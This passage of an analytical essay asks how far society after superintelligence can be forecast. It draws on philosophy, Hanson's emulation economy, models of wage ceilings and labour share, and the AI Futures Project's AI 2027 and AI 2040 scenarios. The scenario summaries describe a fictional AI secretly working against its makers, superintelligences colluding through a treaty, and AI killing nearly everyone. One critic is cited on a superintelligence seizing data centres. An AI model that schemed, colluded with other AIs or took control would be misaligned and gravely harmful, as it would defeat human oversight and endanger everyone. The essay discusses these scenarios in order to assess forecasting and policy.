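In *Transformative Choice*, Paul (2015) considers a childless woman deciding whether to become a parent. She may know the probabilities well, such as how many parents sleep badly and how many get divorced. On Paul's view she still can't assign a value to being a parent, because she doesn't know what it would be like for her. Paul concludes that she cannot decide rationally if she bases her choice on what she thinks it would be like. Parenthood may also change her preferences, so that she has to choose between satisfying her current preferences and those she would have as a parent. Paul suggests that she decide instead whether she wants to find out what that life is like.

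In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew begins with a smaller example, whether to try Vegemite, which he has never eaten. He thinks decision theory can be reformulated to handle such cases. People who are unsure how much they would value an outcome can assign probabilities to its possible values, just as they do for other uncertainties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman gives a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. If staying childless is worth 4, she should have the child.

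She could get those probabilities by asking parents, especially parents who used to be like her. Paul objects that a person who makes such an intimate decision from statistics about other people is treating herself as a stranger. That may be a fair objection when the decision is whether to have a child, but it has little force against a parliament, which ought to decide from evidence about large numbers of people its members have never met.

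Pettigrew's reply faces a different difficulty when the choice concerns society after superintelligence, because nobody has lived in one and can describe it, as parents can describe having children. People can still assign probabilities, but they can't check them against anyone's experience. Later surveys might not settle the question either. If 95% of people in 2080 say they are happy with their lives, the reason may be that life is good or that the AI systems around them have changed what they want, and those two explanations would support opposite policies today.

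Paul's argument is about evaluation, though, and does not apply to most factual predictions. A childless economist can forecast what parents will spend on shoes. Similarly, one can predict the labour force participation rate without knowing what it would be like to live without work.

### When a way of life stops making sense

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear studied a case in which even the facts became hard to state. The book starts from a remark by Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of Montana. He told his life story to a white friend but would say little about the time after the buffalo disappeared, remarking that "after this nothing happened".

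Plenty Coups said that "nothing happened", even though the Crow had moved to a reservation in the 1880s and he had farmed there and travelled to Washington to defend their land. Lear asks what he could have meant if he was expressing more than sadness. Crow life had centred on hunting and on war with neighbouring peoples. A warrior could plant a decorated stick in the ground during battle to show that he would not retreat past it. Others won honour by touching an armed enemy, which was one way of "counting coup". Once the buffalo were gone and the US government had forbidden war between tribes, nothing a young man did could count as planting the stick bravely, or even as failing to. Cooking dinner no longer helped prepare anyone to hunt or fight. Lear reads the remark as meaning that nothing happened that the old terms for a good life could describe.

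Terms such as "career" and "unemployed" might also stop describing how people live. If they did, the 0% rule in the survey by Karger and colleagues would still produce a number, but the number wouldn't describe what people were doing.

But other people could describe the change without the concepts the Crow lost. A government official in 1870 already had the words for Crow life in 1900, such as "farm", "school" and "ration", and could have predicted a good deal of it. The Crow case is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have described the change beforehand. It is better evidence that an accurate description can leave out what mattered most to the people involved, since "ration" doesn't convey what a Crow warrior had lost. The comparison might not hold after superintelligence, because there may be no group of humans that already has the right words.

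The Crow also managed to plan without them. Plenty Coups said that at about nine years old, in the late 1850s, he dreamed that the buffalo vanished and strange spotted animals took their place. A storm then knocked down every tree but one, where a chickadee lived, a bird known for listening and learning from others. The elders took this to mean that white people would take over the country and that the Crow should learn from them and avoid fighting them. The Crow became allies of the United States and kept part of their land. What Lear calls radical hope is the commitment to a good future that one doesn't yet have the concepts to describe. (Plenty Coups told this story some seventy years later, so memory may have improved the prophecy.)

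### Which claims can present words express?

The invented claims below are sorted only by whether people today can say what would make them true. A claim that can be expressed in today's words may still be very unlikely.

| Claim about society in 2100 | Can present words express it? | Where the wording could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 in every 1,000 people die each year. | Yes | The count needs a rule for whether a copy of someone's mind is a person. |
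| Humans and their machines use 100 times as much energy as in 2025. | Yes | Almost nowhere, because a joule doesn't depend on human customs. |
| Fewer than 10% of adults work for pay. | Yes, as long as pay exists | If money disappears, 0% would be true but misleading. |
| Most adults live with a partner. | Partly | Someone has to decide whether an AI companion counts. |
| Most university physics rests on principles that nobody has yet proposed. | Yes, without naming the principles | To state the principles would be to propose them. |
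| Most people say that their lives have meaning. | Yes, as an answer to a survey | "Meaning" may come to refer to something else. |
| The activity that people find most meaningful is ___. | Only if the activity already has a name | The right answer may not exist yet. |

The claims about physics and meaningful activity both face MacIntyre's problem with the wheel. Physicists can say what a new principle would have to do, such as explain measurements that present theories get wrong. It is harder to say what an unknown activity would have to do to make a life feel worthwhile. A Crow elder in 1850 could have correctly predicted that young men would one day stop counting coup, but not that many of his descendants would care passionately about high-school basketball. James Naismith did not invent the game until 1891, so the elder would have had to invent it himself to describe it.

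## The case that physics and economics allow a partial description

Some economists think they can describe part of the society after superintelligence from limits that apply regardless of which people or machines live in it. In a similar way, a Crow elder in 1850 who could not have described basketball could still have said that players of any running game would eventually get tired.

In his July 1998 post, Hanson argued that knowledge of the future doesn't suddenly drop to nothing beyond some point. He was answering one correspondent who held that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do unless the laws of physics ruled it out, and another who wasn't sure that even natural selection would still apply. Hanson replied that "Human insight isn't indexed much by year of applicability". He said that no library has a book on banking after the Singularity, but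 good bankers already know things relevant to it. He added that people knew more about the year 2098 in 1998 than they had in 1898, and would probably know more again ten years later.

The reply is right about some of what a banker knows. She knows that lenders who can't tell good borrowers from bad ones have to charge both more, which would also be true if the borrowers were machines that could hide their plans. She also knows that customers like a branch with parking, but that knowledge will stop being useful if customers stop visiting branches. Old knowledge applies to a new society only where its conditions still hold, so a forecaster who relies on it has to state them.

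### One technology, worked through

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes a single new technology, brain emulation, and describes what would follow. Somebody scans a human brain in fine detail and runs a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The resulting "em" has the mental habits of the person scanned. Its owner can copy it like any other file and run it faster or slower than a human brain. Nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so apart from small tweaks ems remain human in character. Hanson then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation.

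Hanson bases his wage prediction on how easily ems can be copied. Suppose the hardware for one em rents for $1 an hour and ems with some skill earn $10 an hour. Each extra copy then earns $9 an hour more than it costs, so copying continues until the added workers push the wage close to $1. Hanson expects that once ems of about 1,000 different people compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost.

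Copying also speeds up growth, as Hanson explains in an article for the Angle Journal (2015). A factory owner today who doubles the machines but can't find more workers gets less than twice the output. An em economy avoids this problem because it can make workers as fast as machines. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based on how long present-day factories would need to produce their own mass in equipment and on how growth sped up in earlier eras. The world economy now takes about 15 years to double, according to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. At one doubling a month, the em economy would be about 17 million (2²⁴) times larger after two years.

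Ems can meet in virtual reality, so traffic no longer limits the size of cities. Hanson puts most ems in a few hot, dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the volume. But signals between ems cannot travel faster than light. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react. An em that runs 1,000 times faster reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, during which light travels 30 km, enough for a round trip to a point 15 km away. Hanson also gives 15 km as the greatest distance at which ems of that speed could meet comfortably. This limit is about as solid as a prediction about unfamiliar minds can be, because the only thing it requires knowing about them is how fast they think.

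Family life would change because ems don't need sex to reproduce. Training one adult and copying it many times is cheaper than raising many children, so children would be rare, and most ems would have lived 50 subjective years or more. Romantic couples would probably persist. All the copies of one person would form a "clan", which its members would trust more than people now trust their families. Clans would borrow money and bargain over wages as units. Hanson thinks ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day and would be more religious than people in rich countries are today.

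The prediction about religion is much weaker than the one about distance. Hanson reasons that poor farming societies valued religion, hierarchy and hard work, that wealth has loosened those values, and that ems will return to them because they will be poor. But poor farmers feared hunger and disease, and an em in a beautiful virtual house need fear neither. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, argues on Econlib (2016) that human nature hardly changes between eras, since Shakespeare's characters seem at least as believable to him as modern ones. Both men know the same economics and are discussing copies of human minds, yet they disagree about how differently those copies would behave from people today.

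In his second Econlib post (2016), Caplan complains that Hanson's attempts to reassure readers backfire. Hanson points out, for example, that almost all animals and most humans in history lived near subsistence. Someone could fully accept Hanson's forecast and still be horrified by it.

### Which machines came first

The most serious objection to *The Age of Em* as a forecast is that nearly everything in it depends on ems arriving before other kinds of AI reach human ability. Judging by past progress, Hanson expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived, and the em economy to double many times before software got the rest of the way. If software can do most jobs first, few employers will pay for ems, and the society of clans will never form.

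In 2026 the premise looks wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording brain activity, mapping the wiring and building the models, each of which is a separate research field. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. That map is not yet a working emulation, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons.

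Meanwhile, ordinary AI has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and has found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues, who list these examples, don't assume that even a superintelligence could upload a human brain. Current models still fail at much ordinary office work, as Hong found, and "less than halfway" has no agreed measure, so Hanson could dispute how far AI has come. But the order he assumed would require a long stall in ordinary AI and very fast progress in neuroscience.

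Some of his reasoning also applies to AI that isn't copied from humans. His argument about wages assumes only that workers can be copied cheaply, and language models can be. The 15 km limit applies to conversation between any minds that think 1,000 times faster than people. But his account of clans, couples and religion depends on the minds being copies of humans, so it gives no reason to expect the same from other software.

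### A ceiling on wages

The argument about copying also gives a prediction about what humans can earn. Suppose an AI can do a worker's job equally well. Let *w* be the worker's hourly wage and *c* the full cost of getting the same output from the AI:

*c* = (compute needed for an hour's work) × (price of compute) + other costs

Compute means computing capacity, and the other costs include any robot body or human supervision. If *w* is higher than *c*, an employer saves *w* − *c* on every hour by switching. Employers who don't switch have higher costs than competitors who do, and sooner or later lose customers to them. The worker can accept less or leave, but in neither case does the wage for that job stay above *c*. So in the long run

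*w* ≤ *c*

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40 an hour, and an AI needs $200 of compute to do an hour of her work. That compute cost sets a ceiling on her wage, but at $200 the ceiling doesn't affect her. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the ceiling would be $50 after one year, $12.50 after two and about $3 after three. It would drop below $40 during the second year, and she would then have to accept lower pay or lose the job to the AI.

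For easier tasks, the price has already fallen faster than that. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, while a better model cost about $0.04 in early 2025, a 500-fold drop. Genewein and colleagues warn that costs may fall more slowly for work that needs the newest and largest models. Cyber-defence is one example, since attackers will also be buying more compute.

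The bookkeeper may be able to switch to other work. If she can also calm clients during a tax inspection, and an AI would need $60 of compute an hour to do that equally well, her wage ceiling is $60 an hour while she does that work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this to a model of the whole economy, in which the work people can do that would take an AI the most compute sets the limit on their wages. In the model, the long-run limit on a worker's wage is *A* × CEU, where CEU is the amount of compute needed to replace the worker and *A* is the value of what one unit of compute produces.

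In Restrepo's model, the ceiling on wages never reaches zero, because computers that replace a worker could have been making something else. If they could otherwise produce $5 worth of goods in an hour, an employer has to pay $5 to use them, and a person can still earn up to $5 for the same work. The fourfold yearly fall therefore can't continue forever, but the ceiling may still end up below what a person needs to live on.

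The ceiling also takes time to bind. When software first becomes able to do a job, firms may not have enough computers to run it everywhere, which would keep the price of compute high. But the argument doesn't require a theory of what an AI wants or how it thinks. It requires only that buyers prefer the cheaper of two equal services, so the event-horizon thesis, even if true, would not affect the central step.

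### What the models say about wages and labour's share

A limit on one job's wage doesn't show what happens to workers as a whole. To see that, economists also look at the labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working rather than by owning things. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts capital's share in rich countries at 20 to 40% historically, which leaves 60 to 80% for labour.

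Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as a very large number of small tasks, which differ in how much compute a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means in their model that machines can do every task humans can. The models reach different conclusions mainly because they start from different assumptions:

| Model | What it assumes | Wages | Labour share |
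|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, unlimited difficulty | Some tasks always remain too hard for machines, and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. | Keep rising | Remains substantial |
| Korinek and Suh, limited difficulty | Machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years. | Rise at first, then collapse | Falls towards zero |
| Restrepo | Some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and compute grows without limit. | Settle at or below the value of the compute that workers save | Falls towards zero |
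| Trammell and Patel | Robots and AI can fully replace labour. | No specific level | Falls towards zero |

Korinek and Suh find that automation raises wages before it lowers them. At first, machines do the easy tasks and people's work on the rest becomes more valuable. Later, too many people compete for too few tasks. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall at about 83% and lose roughly 85% of their value. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier wage growth would be most confident just before wages started to fall.

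The starting values in the paper's 20-year scenario imply that the wage falls by 64%, from about 1.40 units at the outset to 0.50 after full automation, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. Wages can also fall before machines take over every task, as Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but machines still can't do some tasks, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

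Restrepo's proof that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before seems to contradict this, but it assumes that people before AGI work without computers and that no other equipment or land is scarce. He imagines sending a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. Because a competitive economy employs people where they add most, they must earn at least that much outside the zone. But real workers earn what they do partly because they have trucks, offices and farmland, and in the zone they would have to outbid the AI economy for these. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with machines, and after full automation the wage falls to what a person could produce with none. The two results are compatible, but only Korinek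 and Suh's describes people whose wages, like those of today's workers, depend partly on equipment they could lose.

Whether wages rise or fall depends on what else a model includes. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even if some tasks always remain for people. When they let AI speed up research instead, wages can recover and rise without limit.

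The prediction about labour's share is more robust, because it follows whenever wages have a ceiling and output doesn't. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a total income of 100, and their pay stays the same while the economy doubles ten times, which takes about 42 years at 18% annual growth. They then earn 60 out of 102,400, or about 0.06%.

Restrepo's own figures suggest that the starting point is a long way off. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold, and perhaps 8 million-fold, to match the world's 8 billion people, unless AI needs less computation than a brain for the same work. His theorem describes where labour's share ends up and gives no date. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory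 council for Anthropic.)

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes Trammell and Patel's version. He complains that their argument mixes separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out, and that he loses track of them. Wear matters because owners who must constantly replace their robots keep less of the income from them.

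### Where the ceiling gives way

People still pay to watch human chess players, although Stockfish would beat them all. The audience is paying partly to see a human, so cheaper computing doesn't limit a grandmaster's fee. Korinek and Suh call work that people choose to keep for humans "nostalgic jobs", and give priests and judges as possible examples. They show that with enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

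Restrepo doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He thinks enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, so a preference for people raises the ceiling without removing it. That is plausible for treating a sick child, whose parents want a cure, but less plausible for hearing confession, because some believers would think a confession to a machine invalid however good the machine was. Economists can work out what follows if people spend 5% or 50% of their income on human company, but not how much people will spend.

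Restrepo suggests that people might also keep some jobs because automating them may not be worth the compute. An economy needs more energy to keep growing, but it can grow with a fixed amount of live music or hospitality. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated, but in his paper he calls this only an "intriguing possibility". People who keep such jobs still earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

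Law can remove the ceiling that the cost of AI puts on a job's wage. If a statute requires a human judge, it doesn't matter that an AI would be cheaper. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that begins to hold back automation in year 14 of their 20-year scenario. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. A government might accept this if every other government did too, but rivals that automate will soon be far richer and probably better armed. Hanson likewise thinks a worldwide limit on copying ems could keep their wages up, but that enforcing it would take intensive surveillance.

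The ceiling limits wages but not incomes, so ownership matters a great deal. Shares worth $10,000 that grew at 18% a year would be worth about $274,000 after twenty years, while someone with no shares and no job would still have nothing. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The US figure for income before redistribution is 0.42. It would rise to about 0.75 if all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

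Governments could redistribute that income, and Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But owners can move their investments abroad. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new money in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade with a 5% return, or after a year with a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need international agreement. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as public property like land. A typical family's life would differ more between these policies than between most of the models in the table.

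All of this also assumes that people own AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, points out that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that property claims hold at any scale and that humans still control their investments when their minds are "overmatched". Those assumptions are reasonable for AI that replaces a bookkeeper but much less safe for superintelligence, which Restrepo distinguishes from the AGI in his model. If a superintelligence takes the data centres, the shares are worthless, and it may not hire anyone at any wage.

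### Claims that hold and claims that don't

Upper limits are the most reliable predictions, and those from physics don't depend on who owns what. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, about 110 doublings from today's 10²¹. An economy whose compute doubled every month would reach that limit in roughly nine years, so monthly doubling can't continue for a century, however capable the machines are. If the estimate were off by a factor of a million, the time to reach the limit would change by less than two years.

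Conditional claims can also be strong if the condition includes the relevant laws. A forecaster can say what follows from each law without knowing which one a later society will pass. If two families start out equally rich, and one saves enough for its fortune to grow by 12% a year while the other's grows by 10%, the first will be six times as rich after 100 years and more than 200 times as rich after 300. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, the most patient savers would eventually own nearly everything. This form of selection works whether the savers are misers, charities or machines. But if governments put a permanent cap on inequality, they think the future could belong to the people with the most children instead.

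Totals are easier to forecast than their parts, as with the life insurer's customers. If machines can do all work and output keeps growing, we can reasonably expect labour's share of income to become very small. Predicting which jobs would make up that share would be much harder.

Customs and institutions are even harder to predict, because many different ones fit the same totals. What people value is usually an assumption in these models, not a result. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), for example, calculate how heavily a government should tax autonomous AI systems, and find that the answer depends on how much people care about the future compared with the present. Economists can't derive that preference from the price of compute. They also can't derive how people will live once they no longer earn wages, since people who already live without wages, such as monks and retirees, have very different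 routines and obligations.

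## The case for writing detailed scenarios that may be wrong

An economist can show that wages collapse under certain conditions without saying what a former bookkeeper does afterward, but a scenario writer has to decide, because the people in a story must be doing something. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, thinks being forced to decide is useful, even if the decision turns out wrong.

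### How the group builds a scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they began *AI 2027* with no particular ending in mind. They started from the present day, wrote the first period, and kept asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They scrapped the story and started over many times until they had one they found plausible. It ended badly, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same starting point to show a more hopeful outcome.

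The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* adds a check for whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If two governments sign a treaty in one chapter, the writer has to ask which of them would gain by cheating, then either show the cheating or explain what prevents it. Governments do sometimes act against their own interests, out of ignorance or poor coordination, but the writer has to give the reason.

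One reader replied that this check "goes out the window" with a president like Donald Trump, because if Xi Jinping insulted him on television over AI, American policy would change even though American interests had not. That is a fair warning to anyone who treats such a story as a forecast, since people don't always follow their incentives.

### Life after superintelligence in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that may be working against its makers.

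In the first ending, the company carries on. By 2029 the American and Chinese superintelligences have arranged a peace treaty between their countries that is secretly a deal between the two AIs. Humans realise they are obsolete. A few sell scrap to the robot economy, managers pretend to manage, and others relax on a luxurious basic income. Most people spend their time on new forms of entertainment. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

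In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut off Agent-4 and build successors whose reasoning they can read, and in April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence that shares its makers' goals. By 2029 many diseases have cures, and foreign aid and basic incomes have ended poverty even in developing countries. Everyone has enough, but the average person is less able than ever to afford a penthouse in Manhattan. Some people have makeshift government jobs, others turn to religion, and most can ask a superintelligent adviser on their phone what to do with their lives.

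The early chapters contain figures that anyone could check, such as a forecast that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks. Later chapters still include a few numbers (in the first ending the Dow Jones index passes one million), but they describe daily life with words like "many" and "most". The second ending has a chapter for every month of 2028 up to November, then one chapter each for 2029 and 2030. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that life will probably change much more dramatically by about 2035, and refer readers to Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* for what the long run might look like.

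Another note lists decisions that the story leaves open, including who owns the resources in space, what rights digital minds have, and whether people may copy their own minds without limit or use AI to make sure that their children never lose their faith. These decisions would determine much of social life, so the second ending is best read as a description of the first two years or so after superintelligence. The penthouses may be its most reliable detail, because desirable addresses stay scarce however capable AI becomes.

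### Plan A and its numbers

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China sign a deal in 2029. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect and let AI advance only to about the level of top human experts. Researchers then spend years working out how to build smarter AI that can be trusted.

The AI Futures Project describes the deal in Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, but says that "the *subsequent effects depicted* are predictions". The plan's social claims are therefore conditional forecasts, which nobody will be able to score unless governments adopt the plan.

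In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the text of Plan A, describes a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that under the plan the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

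Because these are numbers, people can check them against each other. From 2033 to 2035 the dividend doubles six times, while an economy that doubles every year would double only twice. The two figures may be compatible. The dividend is tied to the production of compute, which could grow faster than everything else, and Alexander says that the dollar amounts allow for extreme deflation. But to score the $1.6 million figure, people would first have to choose a price index. If compute becomes almost free and Manhattan penthouses don't, that choice could change the answer by a large factor.

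In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist's low-end figure for 2050 was 45.5%, even under rapid AI progress. Plan A's figure is 8% some fifteen years earlier, in a world that has deliberately slowed AI down. The two figures count people somewhat differently, but that can't explain such a large gap.

All of these figures describe the decade before superintelligence, which Plan A delays until 2040. In that decade, AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. The 2040 date is loose. Alexander writes that superintelligence comes so soon after humans give AI the final say over nuclear weapons "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time.

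### The part moved to the back

Alexander says the group took what happens after 2040 out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington might be put off by a discussion of which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. The material went into an epilogue and a supplement on governing space. That is understandable for a group that wants to influence a government, but officials who read only the main text will miss the claims about society after superintelligence.

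The epilogue addresses who owns space, a question *AI 2027* left open. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes an arrangement in which everyone receives claims on distant resources. Because people can exchange these claims for assets on Earth, those who were rich before advanced AI end up controlling most of space. The arrangement also gives 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically and provides universal rights, which readers of the plan take to include bans on slavery and torture.

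Unlike a promise to share the benefits of AI, this plan is specific enough for a lawyer to start drafting and for people to argue about. The post compares it to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few people within a decade. It proposes banning people from selling their shares, because in the far future more energy would mean a longer life. On that reasoning, someone with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. A commenter on another forum doubted that the sales would happen at all, arguing that if everyone owns a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

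The epilogue's rules are only an illustration. In the same forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one of its authors wrote that the AIs might be able to solve nearly all these problems, and that in practice people should mostly leave the solutions to them. The group wanted to sketch what a solution might look like instead of stopping at "handoff to the AIs". The authors expect somebody wiser to choose the actual rules later, using knowledge that nobody has yet, so Popper's difficulty applies here too.

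### Testing a policy by writing its story

The AI Futures Project also uses scenarios to test policies, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who supports a policy tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks that many AI proposals fail this test. Some turn out to be slogans, such as a call for democratic and multinational development from someone who can't say what that would involve. Others rely on a bad analogy, set goals whose consequences nobody has thought through, assume that rivals will ignore their own interests, or include steps that contradict each other. A proposal may also be sensible but miss the main problem.

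Retraining is the group's example of a bad analogy. Earlier machines created new kinds of work, so it made sense to teach displaced workers to do it. Suppose that AI can now do all office work and an accountant retrains as an electrician. The story has to include how long AI researchers take to build a robot electrician. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, AI surpasses top experts at nearly every cognitive task in February 2028, and by May new robots match human dexterity for most movements, although there are too few of them to take everyone's job. An electrician's apprenticeship takes about four years. If robots lagged fifteen years behind office software, retraining would be well worth the money. Korinek and Suh's model already implies that retraining can't protect wages once machines do every task. To write the story, someone also has to choose how long robots lag behind office software,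 and most of the policy's value depends on the length of that gap.

The group uses liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, as an example of a policy that misses the main problem. In the story's autumn of 2027, OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is dangerous, and its rival DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it loses the race if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, since no court would be left to hear the case if the AI took over. The group accepts that liability might work against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, or as a modest part of a larger package. A policy's failure in one story is therefore weak evidence against it, unless its supporters expect that story to come true, as the group worries many of them do.

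The best evidence that the method works comes from the group's own drafts. The authors wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. Then they noticed that neither side could trust such a deal without ways to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and they changed their real policy priorities as well. (This is their own account, but it names a specific mistake and a specific change.)

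The group compares a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which helps eliminate unrealistic bids but doesn't prove that the builder deserves the contract. It also admits that scenarios have four drawbacks. A story follows one path without giving probabilities, so readers can't tell which details the authors are sure of or which ones matter, and they may argue about a date included for narrative flow. Stories take longer to read than a list of principles. Writing one can make its authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. They may also focus on one future and neglect policies that would work in others.

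Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, notes that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much detail, so those proposals are more likely to contain hidden contradictions. He is probably right. The extra detail also gives critics far more to attack in Plan A than in a vaguer plan, so the number of faults they find is a poor guide to which plan is worse.

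### Twenty details at 90%

Suppose a story contains twenty details that are independent of one another, and each has a 90% chance of coming true. The chance that all of them do is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So the story has an 88% chance of being wrong somewhere. With a hundred such details, the chance that it is entirely right falls to about 1 in 38,000.

Suppose a story contains twenty details, each with a 90% chance of being right. The expected number of correct details is 20 × 0.9 = 18, whether or not the details depend on each other. If they are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least sixteen are right. Someone who prepared for the whole story would then be ready for most of what happened, even if the story as a whole was false. Details in a real story usually depend on each other. If all twenty follow from the same treaty, they may come true or fail together, and the chance that the whole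 story is right could be as high as 90%.

The sum overrates any detail that comes late in a long chain of events. If a story needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of reaching the end is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An outcome that can only come about that way should be given no higher probability. Other outcomes can come about in many ways. In both endings of *AI 2027*, a large part of the population lives on a basic income, although one ending leads to extinction and the other to prosperity. That makes the basic income more likely than the 6–4 vote, but the same people wrote both endings, so the agreement between them is weak evidence.

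A scenario doesn't have to be likely to be useful for testing a policy. People running a fire drill that assumes a kitchen fire may discover that the back door is locked, which needs fixing wherever the next fire starts. Deciding whether a policy is good overall is harder, because that depends on how the policy does across many possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Larsen wants a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive.

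### Is Plan A too absurd to use?

In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes in favour of faster economic growth, proposes a rule for scenarios, "absurdum in uno, absurdum in omnibus". If a key premise is plainly absurd, readers can treat the whole scenario as absurd. The rule is similar to one that lets juries disregard everything a witness says if the witness lied about one material fact. Pethokoukis is inclined to apply his rule to *AI 2040*, and he thinks its economic argument is weak even for someone who accepts the technological one.

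Applied to every detail, the rule would reject almost any long story, but Pethokoukis limits it to key premises. The damage from a false premise depends on how much of the scenario relies on it. A witness who lies once will probably lie again, but authors who are wrong about growth may still be right about how to count chips. Without extreme growth, the plan could not pay the $1.6 million dividend. It would also be harder to defend politically, because Alexander argues for it partly by saying that AI will create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. He expects readers to find triple-digit growth crazy and refers them to the plan's economics supplement. He also concedes that if AI brings only a few innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters.

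Others find the politics unrealistic. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" because leaders suddenly set aside greed and personal interest. When the reviewer asked whether a more optimistic message would sell better, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that its aim was careful analysis, not persuasion. Alexander answers the fairy-tale charge more directly, writing that America is wise in the story by "narrative fiat", while all other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they would benefit.

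The equilibrium check applies to every country except the one receiving the advice. That is reasonable in a recommendation, since there is little point in giving advice while assuming nobody will take it. But it makes the social forecasts much more conditional than they look. The dividend and the 8% depend on the United States making good decisions for years after it signs the treaty.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out an incentive the group may have overlooked. The reader argued that if American leaders really believed superintelligence was this dangerous, they would take over the AI companies themselves, and if they didn't believe it, they would have no reason to make a deal with China. The group had already imagined something similar in the second ending of *AI 2027*, where the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five companies' most advanced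 AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

### Jack Clark's calendar

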